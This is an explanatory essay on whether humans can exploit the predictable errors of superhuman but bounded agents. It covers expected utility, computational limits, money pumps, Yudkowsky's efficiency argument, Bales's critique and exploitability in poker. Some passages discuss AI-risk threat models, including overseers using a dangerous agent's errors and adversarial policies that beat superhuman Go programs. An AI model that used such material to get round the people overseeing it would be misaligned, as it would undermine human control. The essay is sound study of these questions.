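# Can humans exploit a superhuman agent that is far from ideally rational?

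## Ideal rationality, the limits of computation and what it means to be exploited

In decision theory, an ideally rational agent has fully consistent probabilities, always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and has unlimited computation. No physical agent can meet this standard. People and machines all fall far short of it, including superhuman machines, which outperform the best humans at some task or across most tasks. Programs have been superhuman at chess and Go for years. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect systems with the same kind of advantage in much wider fields, and some have asked whether humans could exploit the errors these systems will still make.

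### Expected utility

Suppose someone offers a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses this bet to lead into the general rule. Money is a poor measure of what an agent wants, so the rule replaces it with utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome. Agents also rarely know the true chances, so the rule uses credences, which are the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act $a$ is then

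$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where $S$ is the set of ways the world might be, $Cr(s)$ is the agent's credence in the state $s$, and $U(s_a)$ is the utility of what happens if the agent does $a$ in that state. For someone whose last £4 is the bus fare home, losing it might have a utility of −12, while winning £10 still has a utility of 10. The bet then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1, and an ideal agent declines it. The formula puts no restriction on what the agent wants. An ideally rational agent could devote itself to collecting bottle tops.

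### Bounded agents

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, so it must approximate. The economist Herbert Simon wrote about "bounded rationality" and used chess as one of his examples. Both players can see the whole board. Their uncertainty is what Simon, quoted in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, called "uncertainty introduced into a perfectly certain environment by inability" to compute. A perfect player would know the result from the opening position.

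*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) includes a small packing puzzle. There are ten items, each with a value and a weight, and the task is to choose the most valuable set that weighs no more than 265. A natural shortcut is to take the items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. This gives five items with a total value of 322. They weigh 223, which leaves 42 units of capacity, and every remaining item is heavier than that. The best set has only three items, with values of 141, 160 and 74. They weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375 together, so someone who uses the shortcut gets about 14% less than the best achievable value.

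People do badly at such puzzles when the shortcut alone isn't enough. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, about 77% of participants found the answer when the shortcut alone would have produced it, but only about 7% did when they had to choose four items correctly before the shortcut could complete the packing.

A bounded agent may have good reason to tolerate errors like this. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes formal models in which such an agent weighs expected utility against things like the effort of deliberation. If the effort of finding the better packing outweighs the 53 points it would gain, the agent is better off leaving the mistake uncorrected.

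### Why the gap does not close

With ten items a computer can simply try all 1,024 selections. Each further item doubles the number, and at 400 items it passes $10^{120}$.

That figure happens to have a physical meaning. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations on about $10^{90}$ bits since it began. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits the number of operations a system can perform each second in proportion to its energy, and Lloyd applied that limit to all the matter within the cosmic horizon over the age of the universe.

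The board game Go has more positions than this. Its board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white, which makes $3^{361}$ or about $1.74 \times 10^{172}$ arrangements. The online encyclopedia MathWorld gives this as an upper bound on the number of legal positions; roughly one arrangement in a hundred is legal. If every operation in the history of the universe had examined a different legal position, together they would have covered less than one in $10^{50}$ of them.

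A problem with an enormous number of possible answers can still be easy if there is a shortcut. For example, people can add two forty-digit numbers without searching through all the possible answers. So the size of Go does not settle whether ideal rationality is computationally feasible. That depends on whether reliable shortcuts exist for the things an ideal agent must do, including Bayesian inference, which is the revision of probabilities in light of evidence.

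Programs often store probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only some of the others. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that exact inference, or computing exact probabilities from such a network, is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a fair coin flip, and a final variable is true only when the flips solve the puzzle. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when a solution exists, so a program that could quickly compute the probabilities in every network could also quickly determine whether each such puzzle has a solution. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is "NP-hard", or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities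 with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

These results concern the general case. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomised method for networks in which no probability is too extreme, since the difficulty comes from variables that are close to certain. A bounded agent can therefore be very near the ideal on some problems and far from it on others.

The results also rest on the unproved assumption that NP-hard problems lack quick methods. Whether they do depends on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported that the question was publicly unsettled in late November 2026 and that most computer scientists believed the answer is no. That autumn, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026)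 refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size. OpenAI also published a refutation. The refutations have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could hold a larger one. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutations, then raised it to 96% when AI systems proved an algebraic version of the conjecture.

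One part of ideal rationality is out of reach no matter how much computing power an agent has. An agent with fully consistent probabilities must be certain of every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possible state of the world. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it is a logical truth.

Economists usually reply that an agent need not do these calculations as long as it behaves as if it had. Bossaerts and colleagues reject this reply because an agent whose choices always matched the right answers to an intractable problem would have solved the problem somehow, which would mean it was not intractable. Bales accepts that the computational demands are real but doesn't think they are decisive. An agent can divide the world into categories coarse enough to make the calculations manageable, though it loses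 detail, or it can follow a procedure that approximates the ideal.

### Coherence and the money pump

An agent is coherent if its beliefs and choices follow the rules of probability and expected utility. An observer can often test for coherence by comparing the agent's answers with one another, without knowing the correct answers.

One of the rules is that preferences must not run in a circle. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015, gives an example of what can happen when they do. A traveller in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, and pays 50 dollars for a taxi there. In San Francisco, the traveller would rather be in San Jose, and pays another 50 dollars. In San Jose, the traveller would rather be in Berkeley, and pays 50 dollars more. The traveller is now back at the start, 150 dollars poorer, and might make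 the same trip again. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

A money pump shows a loss only relative to a fixed account of what the agent values. Bales points out that the agent's preferences can always be redescribed so that it got what it wanted. The traveller might enjoy taxi rides, for example, or might want to be in San Francisco at noon, in San Jose at one and in Berkeley at two, in which case the three fares bought exactly what the traveller wanted.

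Inconsistent beliefs can also be exploited with a version of the money pump. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 but always pay exactly $1.

An intelligent agent would hardly fall for that, but thinking itself can produce a subtler inconsistency. Arbital gives the example of a theorem A and a lemma B that is very useful in proving A. A bounded agent asked how probable A is might answer 30%. If it is then asked how probable it is that A and B are both true, the mention of B may help it see how to prove A, so that it answers 50%. But A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. Although the agent did not hold both opinions at the same moment, a trader could have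 bought a ticket on A from it for 30 cents and then sold it a ticket on "A and B" for 50. Whenever the second ticket pays, so does the first, so the trader is certain to keep at least 20 cents. To plan this, though, the trader had to know beforehand that B would help prove A, which the agent had not yet worked out.

### Exploitability and the best response

Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain from an agent's errors. It has an exact meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The best response to a known opponent is the strategy that does best against that opponent, and the value of the game is what each side can secure against perfect play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent's exploitability as the amount by which a best response to it beats that value.

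In rock-paper-scissors, where the winner takes one point from the loser and a tie scores nothing, the value of the game is zero. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds, loses 30% and ties the rest, gaining an average of 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.1 points a round, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

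An opponent who does not notice the habit and plays all three moves equally often cannot be exploited, but misses the 0.1 points to be gained from the habit. An opponent who switches to always playing paper gains those points, but would lose a full point every round to anyone who answered with scissors.

The opponent also has to detect the habit. Over 200 rounds the player throws rock about 80 times, while an unbiased player would average 67. An unbiased player would reach a count that high by chance about 3% of the time, so a careful opponent would have good evidence of the habit but not proof. A smaller bias would take longer to detect and would give the opponent less of an advantage once found.

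Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in sufficiently small games, including some forms of poker, but not in Go. An opponent that beats a Go program by using its errors establishes only a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because a better exploiter may exist.

### From an error to a loss

Bossaerts and colleagues attach a security to each of the ten items in their packing puzzle. It pays one dollar if the item belongs to the best packing and nothing otherwise. An agent that trusted the shortcut would value five of these securities at a dollar each, although three of them are worthless. It would also sell the security on the item worth 160 for almost nothing, although that one pays a dollar. The agent would be just as far from ideal rationality if there were nobody to trade with. For the agent to be exploited, somebody must find the error, be able to trade in those securities,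 and earn more from the trades than the search cost. Knowing where this one shortcut goes wrong is enough, so the opponent does not have to be ideally rational, or even better than the agent at packing in general.

Bales makes the same distinction for advanced AI. Others will exploit a flaw in a system's preferences only if they know about it, want to take advantage of it and have the means. For example, if the flaw concerns a rare mineral, only an agent with access to that mineral can exploit it. Fraud, which relies on false information, and threats, which rely on force, can also succeed against an agent whose preferences are perfectly coherent.

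An agent can be far from ideally rational and still be what Yudkowsky calls efficient relative to humans, meaning that it makes no errors in a given domain that humans can systematically predict. Wang and colleagues thought that Go programs had to have weak spots, because perfect play is intractable. They also expected the weak spots to be hard to find, since a program that trains by playing against itself will tend to have already encountered the easy exploits and learned to withstand them.

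## The argument that a superhuman agent's errors are out of human reach

Ideal rationality is a fixed standard, whereas efficiency, in Yudkowsky's sense, is relative to a particular observer. An efficient agent may make many errors, some of them large, as long as the observer cannot predict them. Yudkowsky has also argued that strong optimisation should leave an agent without any large inconsistency that humans could foresee. If he is right, people who try to outwit a superhuman agent by exploiting its irrationality will usually fail.

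### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to an observer and within some domain, if the observer cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates, such as a tendency to guess too high. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy is always at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

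The example for beliefs is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence, an agent far beyond all humans, would not know the exact number, and its estimate might be well off. But people should not expect to know beforehand that the estimate will be 10% too high. If their reasoning showed this, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate. Similarly, share prices in busy markets are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

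Arbital's example for plans is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will adopt one plan, and an onlooker thinks of a second that would produce more paperclips. The onlooker should doubt the prediction, but should not conclude that the agent will adopt the second plan, because a third may be better still. If the agent does adopt the first plan, either that plan has a merit the onlooker missed or the second has a hidden flaw.

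To have both kinds of efficiency, the agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use, and to consider any useful strategy that humans could consider. If the truth were sometimes an idea that people could consider but the agent couldn't, people would predict better than the agent in those cases.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A moderately strong amateur might beat the 1985 program, and might notice that it moved its queen more often than it needed to win. The same amateur could not find such a quirk in the 2015 program. If that program made an odd-looking move, the amateur should assume the move was good.

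This holds only for some observers. Yudkowsky did not think that the chess programs of the time were efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to study a position. The comparison also assumes that the amateur has no help from a machine. Someone with a second chess program and a week to spare might find errors that no unaided person could see.

### From computing costs to unpredictable errors

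Yudkowsky's 2015 argument about coherence is meant to apply to highly optimised agents in general. An agent is optimised, in this sense, to the extent that some process has found and removed whatever made it perform worse. The process could be training, selection among many versions, or the agent's own efforts to improve itself. Arbital presents the argument at some length, but it comes down to four steps:

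1. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any physical agent, so even a superhuman agent will sometimes break the rules of probability and expected utility.
2. If humans can work out in advance that the agent will break a rule in a particular way, the calculation must be fairly cheap. The agent can therefore do it too, and can remove the violation.
3. If a violation is large enough for humans to care about, it does the agent enough damage to be worth removing.
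4. Humans should therefore not expect to predict any large violation in advance.

The agent doesn't need to know any decision theory for this to happen. A traveller who has spent 150 dollars on taxis and ended up back in Berkeley can see that the money is gone and decide not to repeat the trip. If an AI kept making such trips, its programmers would want to change it, and training that rewarded it for having money left would make it less likely to take them.

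Some violations survive in humans. In one version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 10% chance of receiving the corresponding option in the first, so no consistent set of utilities fits both preferences.

Someone could take money from a person with both preferences. Suppose the person holds the 10% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to exchange it for the 9% chance of $5 million. The first roll of a ten-sided die then decides whether the person can still win. If so, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the person pays another penny to switch back. They end up with what they would have had without trading, minus two pennies. A psychologist can predict this pattern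 before meeting the person, so most people are not efficient relative to psychologists.

### What the observer must know beforehand

The violation in the earlier example of the theorem and the lemma is harder to exploit. Anyone who sees both answers can point it out afterwards, but the trader must know before the first question that mentioning lemma B will raise the agent's answer from 30% to 50%.

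If a trader could see within a few minutes that B was a promising lemma, an agent with much more computing power could have tried B before giving its first answer, and the two answers would have agreed. If finding B took the trader weeks of original mathematics, the agent might well have missed it, but the trader would have done weeks of work for a profit of 20 cents. If the argument is right, most of the remaining violations will take more work to find than the profit justifies.

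The trader would have an easier time if the agent's answers were wrong on average. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 30% to each of a hundred unproved statements, and 45 of them turn out to be true. A trader who expected this could buy a ticket on every statement for 30 cents and gain an average of 15 cents per ticket, without knowing any lemmas. But the agent can also study its own record and raise its estimates for similar statements to 45%. Its answers will still rise when it sees a helpful lemma and fall when a promising proof breaks down, but the trader then has to know which will happen in a particular case.

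Yudkowsky also considered the stronger conclusion that advanced agents will strictly obey some theory of rationality designed for limited minds. Arbital describes this as quite plausible but says that the theory is still largely missing. It therefore recommends basing practical conclusions on the weaker claim about what humans can predict.

### Why falling short of the ideal need not make an agent safe

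The argument so far implies a risk only when the agent is compared with the people who might oppose it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the usual version of this comparison. AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than humans at attaining them, so humans face a serious risk to the extent that the goals conflict. This reasoning does not depend on how far the systems are from ideal rationality. A person who loses every game to a chess program is not helped by the fact that perfect play would have won some of those games faster.

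An agent can also be dangerous without being efficient relative to humans. A commenter on Arbital's efficiency page raised this as an objection, writing that efficiency means roughly being smarter than people in every way, while most discussions of AI risk concern systems that are smarter in some ways. In the commenter's view, a system's becoming smarter in every way makes it harder for humans to do anything useful, but doesn't change the basic nature of the safety problem or of the system's economic value. The commenter also thought that assuming an agent was smarter in every way would make the safety problem easier.

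A reply in the same discussion granted that efficiency is a very powerful property and that people often assume it when their conclusion needs much less. It defended the idea mainly as a check on careless predictions. If someone predicts that a very capable AI will do something to achieve some end, and a human can think of a better way to achieve that end, the prediction is probably wrong.

The objection matters for exploitation because humans could not use a dangerous agent's errors against it if agents became efficient before they became dangerous. If an agent can be dangerous while still making errors that people can foresee, the people who oversee it or defend against it may be able to use those errors. How useful the errors are depends on whether they occur in the activities that make the agent dangerous.

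### The loopholes Yudkowsky concedes

Arbital lists several ways the argument could fail, one of which involves violations that do the agent no damage. An agent has no reason to spend even a little computing power on removing these, so they might persist in a form that humans could predict. But humans could not use them to bring about any result the agent would mind or to trick it into wasting resources.

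A harmless habit may still help an observer predict what an agent will do. For example, an agent that is indifferent between two routes might always take the left one. This does it no harm while nobody else cares which route it takes, but it would if someone lay in wait on the left. Whether a violation is harmless can therefore depend on who else is present, and an agent trained without opponents could have habits that are harmful only when it faces one.

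The argument could also fail if the process that made the agent very capable was certain to overlook some particular inconsistency. The agent would also have to tolerate the inconsistency, since otherwise it would modify itself to remove it. Arbital's example is a system that becomes powerful because its makers apply a huge amount of computing power to a fixed set of known algorithms, and then prevent it from changing itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky has estimated a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to threaten human existence will have been under strong and general optimisation pressure, which leaves considerable room for exceptions. Many game-playing programs resemble Arbital's example, since their makers train them by a fixed method and they cannot rewrite themselves when they lose.

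The argument also depends on probability theory and expected utility being the right standard. There might be a better way of reasoning that breaks their rules, and an agent that used it would look incoherent. But humans could predict a specific violation only if they knew the better method, and could exploit that violation only if it led the agent round in circles like the traveller. Finally, even if humans cannot predict any particular violation, it may not follow that they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. Yudkowsky listed this step as a possible weakness, though he knew of no relevant case where it fails.

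Because of these loopholes, Arbital advises developers not to rely on an advanced agent being coherent unless they have further safeguards. It also warns that anyone trying to build a deliberately incoherent agent, perhaps for safety, would have to resist both the training process and the agent's attempts to improve itself.

### A short proof and its assumptions

A comment on Arbital's efficiency page offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that an AI will never knowingly keep a bias, and that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If humans could predict one of these errors, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it. Humans therefore cannot predict any of its errors.

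The proof works only if "better than humans" means better in every instance. An agent might foresee 95 of every 100 errors it makes, while humans foresee only ten. It would be far better than humans at foreseeing its errors, but one or two of the ten that humans foresee could still be among the five it misses.

An agent that could foresee an error may also never have looked for it. Its time is limited and it has to deal with everything that comes up, while an opponent can spend months on one narrow class of situations and needs to find only one flaw. To be safe from all such opponents, the agent would have to search everywhere that any of them might.

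An agent also cannot always remove a bias it knows about. If it learns that it overestimates the number of hydrogen atoms by 10%, it can divide its answer by 1.1. A chess player who learns that they misjudge a certain kind of endgame has no such correction, because knowing that their verdicts are unreliable does not tell them which move to play, and acquiring the missing skill may take a long time. The proof is therefore much more convincing for numerical estimates than for skills.

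The conclusion also follows largely from how the argument defines superintelligence. A program can be superhuman at a task without being superhuman at predicting its own mistakes in that task. The Go programs that Wang and colleagues beat, for example, outplayed the best humans but did not detect when they were about to lose.

### Bales on the costs and benefits of immunity

The philosopher Adam Bales examined a bolder argument than Yudkowsky's. According to this argument, sophisticated AI systems will not be vulnerable to money pumps, only agents that maximise expected utility are invulnerable to them, and so sophisticated systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. Bales thinks the argument fails in several places, and some of the objections also affect the narrower claim about errors within human reach.

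Not every departure from expected utility exposes an agent to a sure loss. Continuity, one of the standard axioms, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to give up B for a gamble between A and C if the risk of C is small enough. Some agents might refuse every such gamble. For example, an AI designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to an outcome with infinitely many people suffering, and would then pay to avoid even the slightest chance of it. Someone could get this agent to pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, or a penny to remove a 0.01% risk. The agent gets something it wants each time, so it does not suffer a sure loss, though the payments may seem foolish.

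Such an agent would not be easy to exploit, either. A swindler might promise it an infinitely good outcome in return for £100. But the swindler might be lying, so the agent would have to ask whether this was the most promising way to use £100 in pursuit of infinite value. Bales thinks the answer would probably be no, so humans can predict this violation without gaining anything from it.

Bales also points to successful institutions that are vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose a company's board has three members who vote on the options X, Y and Z:

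| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each member's preferences are consistent. But Alice and Bob will outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol will outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol will outvote Bob to choose Z over X, so the board's preferences are cyclic. Democracies can get into a similar position when one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Companies and countries compete fiercely, yet many of them keep these procedures. Bales infers that the vulnerability does them little harm, or that majority voting and elections have benefits that outweigh the harm.

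These cases cast doubt on the claim that an error that is easy to foresee is also easy to remove. Anyone can work out with pencil and paper that a board may vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A. To rule this out, the board would have to give one member the final say or adopt some other procedure, and the members may have good reasons not to want that.

Yudkowsky would not regard companies as counterexamples, because Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* denies that they are efficient. No known method combines the strategic abilities of many people into a plan that no individual could improve on. The efficiency page adds that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that investors had recognised for years. The mistake had continued because investors had no way to make money by correcting it. Even so, this is evidence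 that competition alone can leave large, visible errors in place for a long time. It does not establish whether the same would happen in an agent with far more computing power and a single chain of command.

Bales adds a more speculative reason for doubt. Researchers have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility than humans do. A more intelligent agent notices finer distinctions and has preferences about more things, so its preferences can conflict in more ways. Bales describes this as suggestive but not decisive.

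Immunity to money pumps may not protect an agent much, however. Bales observes that people do not usually exploit one another that way. Investors make money from people who understand the market less well, and countries extract concessions by threatening war. An adversary who found that an AI's preferences were perfectly coherent could try another method.

False information is another difficulty for the hydrogen-atom example, which assumes that humans and the superintelligence reason from the same evidence. A person who hides a coin in one hand, while making it look as if it went into the other, can predict which way an observer's guess will be wrong. The person does not need to reason better than the observer, only to know something the observer does not. A capable agent would allow for tricks, especially after the first few, but it cannot deduce facts for which it has no evidence.

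Immunity also has drawbacks besides the computation it requires. Effort spent on making an AI's preferences consistent could have gone into improving its knowledge of finance, for example, which might protect it from more losses. And an agent with circular preferences may have reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and might break the circle by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then be willing to pay to swap C for A, which the original agent would see as paying to make things worse.

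Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits. But these objections don't rule out a weaker claim, that optimisation may push advanced AI towards immunity, particularly in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Since such systems will operate among humans, they might become immune to the kinds of exploitation that humans can manage, and behave like expected-utility maximisers in most of their dealings with people. Bales credits Yudkowsky with this idea. The two therefore disagree much less about human exploitation than the rest of Bales's critique might suggest. They still differ on how strongly optimisation pushes AI towards immunity and how great the drawbacks of becoming immune would be.

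### How much coherence predicts

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. Suppose a creature does nothing but twitch on the ground. Its behaviour maximises expected utility for a utility function that assigns 1 to making exactly those twitches in exactly those circumstances, and 0 to anything else. Any other sequence of actions fits some utility function in the same way. So we can't infer what an agent will do just from the fact that it maximises expected utility, and in particular we can't infer that it will pursue goals in the way that makes people worry about AI.

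Richard Ngo developed the point in 2019 by asking whether an agent's preferences are about states of the world at a given moment or about whole histories. Some ordinary human aims make sense only as preferences about histories. For example, an author might want at least one person to read a certain book in every year of the next thousand, and the state of the world at any single moment is not enough to determine whether that has happened. But if preferences about histories are allowed, the traveller who went round in a circle may have wanted that journey. Restricting preferences to states does not solve the problem, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller is at least a little older and remembers the trip. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor tool for predicting behaviour, and preferred the informal idea of goal-directedness.

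One commenter on Ngo's post proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody who trains or selects an agent cares about the precise order of its twitches, so no utility function over these broader outcomes would single out that order as the best. With this restriction, some behaviour does count as incoherent.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but thinks that Shah concluded too much from this. A tendency towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An agent whose actions could be interpreted as coherent may still be incoherent, because coherence depends on what it actually prefers and believes. Grace imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other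 wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

Another of Grace's examples resembles a money pump. An assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week, which adds morning classes. It then takes a discount of $1 a week in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. If the program actually wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it has a reason to change, and so do its makers and its user, although one could also describe the outcome as exactly what the program wanted. In general, Grace expects such changes to make agents less wasteful and therefore more effective at pursuing their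 goals.

Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still fall into the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure is evidently not overwhelming. Shah has accepted that the hypothesis that a system maximises expected utility has content if one specifies how the system would behave in every possible circumstance. He still maintains that coherence arguments do not imply a risk from AI without further assumptions about the world or what agents want.

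In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous DragonGod (2023) doubted that the pressure would ever produce an agent with a single fixed utility function. DragonGod described values as influences on decisions that vary with context, as they seem to in humans and other animals, and called these conclusions speculative. A commenter replied that agents might still remove the inconsistencies they notice in matters they care about, so that their values stop interfering with one another, without becoming utility maximisers in general. Such an agent might be hard to exploit in familiar situations but easy to exploit in unfamiliar ones.

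The dispute matters less for exploitation than for predicting goals. In a game, the rules determine whether an agent has lost. A chess program built to win has lost when it is checkmated, whatever other goal someone might attribute to it. In open-ended work, what counts as a loss can be much less clear, and the agent, its makers and its users may each have a different standard.

### Questions to ask about a particular error

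Whether an error was within human reach depends first on who found it and what tools they used. A person who notices a program's bad habit while playing against it has shown that the program is not efficient relative to an unaided human. The result is weaker if the discovery required another AI system, millions of practice games or a copy of the program's internal workings, but it becomes more important if people can learn the trick and use it without the machine.

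It also matters whom an error harms. Training and self-correction tend to remove errors that hurt the agent by its own standard or its performance by its makers' standard. An error that harms someone else instead may last much longer, even if everyone can see it. Such an error may be a reason to worry about the agent, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone power over it.

Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a damaging error will not stay predictable for long once people have demonstrated it. It therefore matters how quickly the error is repaired and whether the repair works. If the error survives several attempts to remove it, then fixing an error after noticing it is harder than Yudkowsky assumes.

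Finally, errors differ in whether they change the overall outcome. People may correctly predict a mistake and gain from it each time it occurs, but still lose because the agent is much stronger everywhere else. Even a rare mistake, however, might make the agent lose the whole game whenever an opponent can bring it about.

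## Poker: programs that beat professionals and lose to a purpose-built opponent

Two-player poker is one of the few serious games in which researchers have measured how much a strong program would lose to its best response, the strategy that wins the most against it. They can calculate this loss exactly for one form of the game and put a lower bound on it for a much larger form. Some of these programs have also played professionals, so researchers can compare how people did against them with how a perfect exploiter would do.

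The game is Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call the opponent's bet, or raise it. Before each hand one player puts in a fixed sum, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

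Researchers usually count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other, an average of 750 mbb. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) cites a rule of thumb that a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb.

### Why equilibrium play needs no model of the opponent

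Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent. In two-player poker, the players swap seats after each hand, so the value over a pair of hands is zero. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy therefore cannot lose on average, even without knowing anything about the opponent.

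Bluffing is part of such a strategy. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100 on the last round. Calling means risking 100 chips to win 200. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling earns (1/3) × 200 − (2/3) × 100 = 0, the same as folding, so the opponent gains nothing by knowing how often the player bluffs. If half the bets are bluffs, calling earns 50 chips on average, whereas if none are, the opponent can safely fold every time.

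*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never includes and that loses money even to an equilibrium opponent, such as calling a large bet with hopeless cards. A frequency mistake is taking an action that belongs in equilibrium play too often or too rarely, such as never bluffing. An equilibrium strategy doesn't profit from frequency mistakes, so an opponent who wants to exploit them must leave equilibrium and become exploitable in turn.

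### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs find their strategies with a method that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The regret for an action is the extra amount a player would have earned by choosing it. For example, a player who throws rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player next throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, in proportion to the regrets. In general, if $R^T(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds, its next probability is

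$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(b),\,0)}$$

and if no total is positive, the player chooses at random.

In poker, the program keeps a separate set of totals for every situation a player can face, where a situation includes the player's own cards and everything on the table but not the opponent's cards. The method then runs as follows:

1. The program starts with a random strategy for each player.
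2. In each situation, it calculates what every available action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy.
3. It subtracts what the player's current strategy earns there. It weights the difference by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the player did everything possible to reach it. This weighting is what makes the regret "counterfactual".
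4. It adds the result to the totals and uses the formula to set new probabilities.
5. It repeats this many times and averages each player's strategies over all the rounds.

Each player's average regret shrinks towards zero over many rounds. Neither player could then have done much better against the other's average play with a different fixed strategy, so their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

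### Cepheus and a lifetime of play

Two-player limit hold'em has about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) computed a strategy for all of them with a faster variant of the method. This variant resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that did badly early on is chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb.

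To decide whether that was close enough to perfect, the researchers imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. This comes to 200 × 12 × 365 × 70, or about 61 million hands. The player uses the best response throughout and never makes a mistake. Luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the player needs an average advantage of

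$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds}$$

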